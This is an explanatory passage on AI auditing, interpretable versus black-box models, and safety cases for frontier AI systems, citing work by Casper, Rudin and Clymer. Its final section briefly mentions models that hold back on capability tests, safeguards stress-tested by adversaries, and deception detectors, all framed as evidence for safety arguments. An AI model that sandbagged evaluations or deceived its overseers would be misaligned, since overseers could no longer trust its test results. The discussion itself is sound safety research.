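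Casper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outside auditors who can only send inputs and read outputs will miss failures they could find with access to a model's weights, training data and documentation. With such access, an outside reader could have seen that the first Epic sepsis model used antibiotics as an input and predicted, before any hospital bought it, that its alerts would come late.

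Access to a model's scores and the outcomes that followed may be more useful than access to its workings. Obermeyer and colleagues needed the health-cost algorithm's scores and the patients' health histories to expose its flaw, and the model's weights would not have replaced either. A rule that gave independent researchers protected access to scores, decisions and later outcomes would do more to expose a bad target than one that sent every applicant a better letter. Applicants would still need the letter to correct errors in their own records, because a study of averages would not correct them.

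### Accuracy and interpretability

For tables of meaningful features, such as age or number of missed payments, there is only weak evidence that interpretable models are less accurate than black boxes, although people often defend black boxes on this ground. The readable pneumonia model was no less accurate than a random forest. The neural network was much more accurate than logistic regression in the 1990s, but that comparison covered only two particular methods.

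In 2018 the scoring company FICO released records of home-equity loan applicants and challenged researchers to build a black box and explain it. *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (Rudin and Radin, 2019) describes how Rudin's team entered an interpretable model instead, after finding that here too it was about as accurate as the black boxes they tried.

Rudin argues that when data are noisy, many different models fit them about equally well, and a large set of good models is likely to include a simple one. The argument is plausible for loan default and reoffending, which nobody predicts very well. But it doesn't guarantee that such a model exists for a given task, and finding one can take expert work that a lender may not want to pay for.

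It is also weaker for images and text, partly because a pixel has no meaning on its own. Rudin and others have built image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, such as a bird's head with heads of known species. These classifiers came close to ordinary networks in accuracy, but a person looking at two matched patches still has to guess whether the model matched their colour or their shape. For writing or translating open-ended text, no model that a person can read in full performs nearly as well as the large networks.

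A small loss of accuracy can matter. If 500 of 100,000 people screened have a disease, a readable model that catches 85% of them misses 15 more people than a black box that catches 88%, and a patient might well prefer the black box. But the comparison should use data from another site and labels that someone has checked. If the black box gained its three points by using the make of the scanner as a clue, it would lose them at a hospital with different scanners. A team can also use both kinds of model by fitting a readable one first and investigating any cases that only the black box gets right.

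### Safety cases for frontier models

Developers of the most capable AI systems can't offer a readable model, so they have to argue that a system is safe in some other way. One way is a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. The format is borrowed from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and it resembles Kane's argument-based approach to validity.

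Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four kinds of argument a developer could make:

- The system is unable to cause a catastrophe.
- Outside controls would stop it if it tried.
- It would behave well even though it could do harm.
- Credible AI advisers judge it to be safe.

Arguments from inability, control and good behaviour each need different evidence. To argue inability, the developer must show that a low test score reflects a lack of ability rather than a poor test or a model that held back. To argue control, it can have people or other models try to defeat the safeguards, which is closer to an experiment. To argue good behaviour, it may need to know what happens inside the model. In 2024 Anthropic published three hypothetical sketches of safety cases, one of which relied on interpretability to argue for good behaviour. A deception detector tested only on lies the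 model was told to tell would not be enough to support such an argument.
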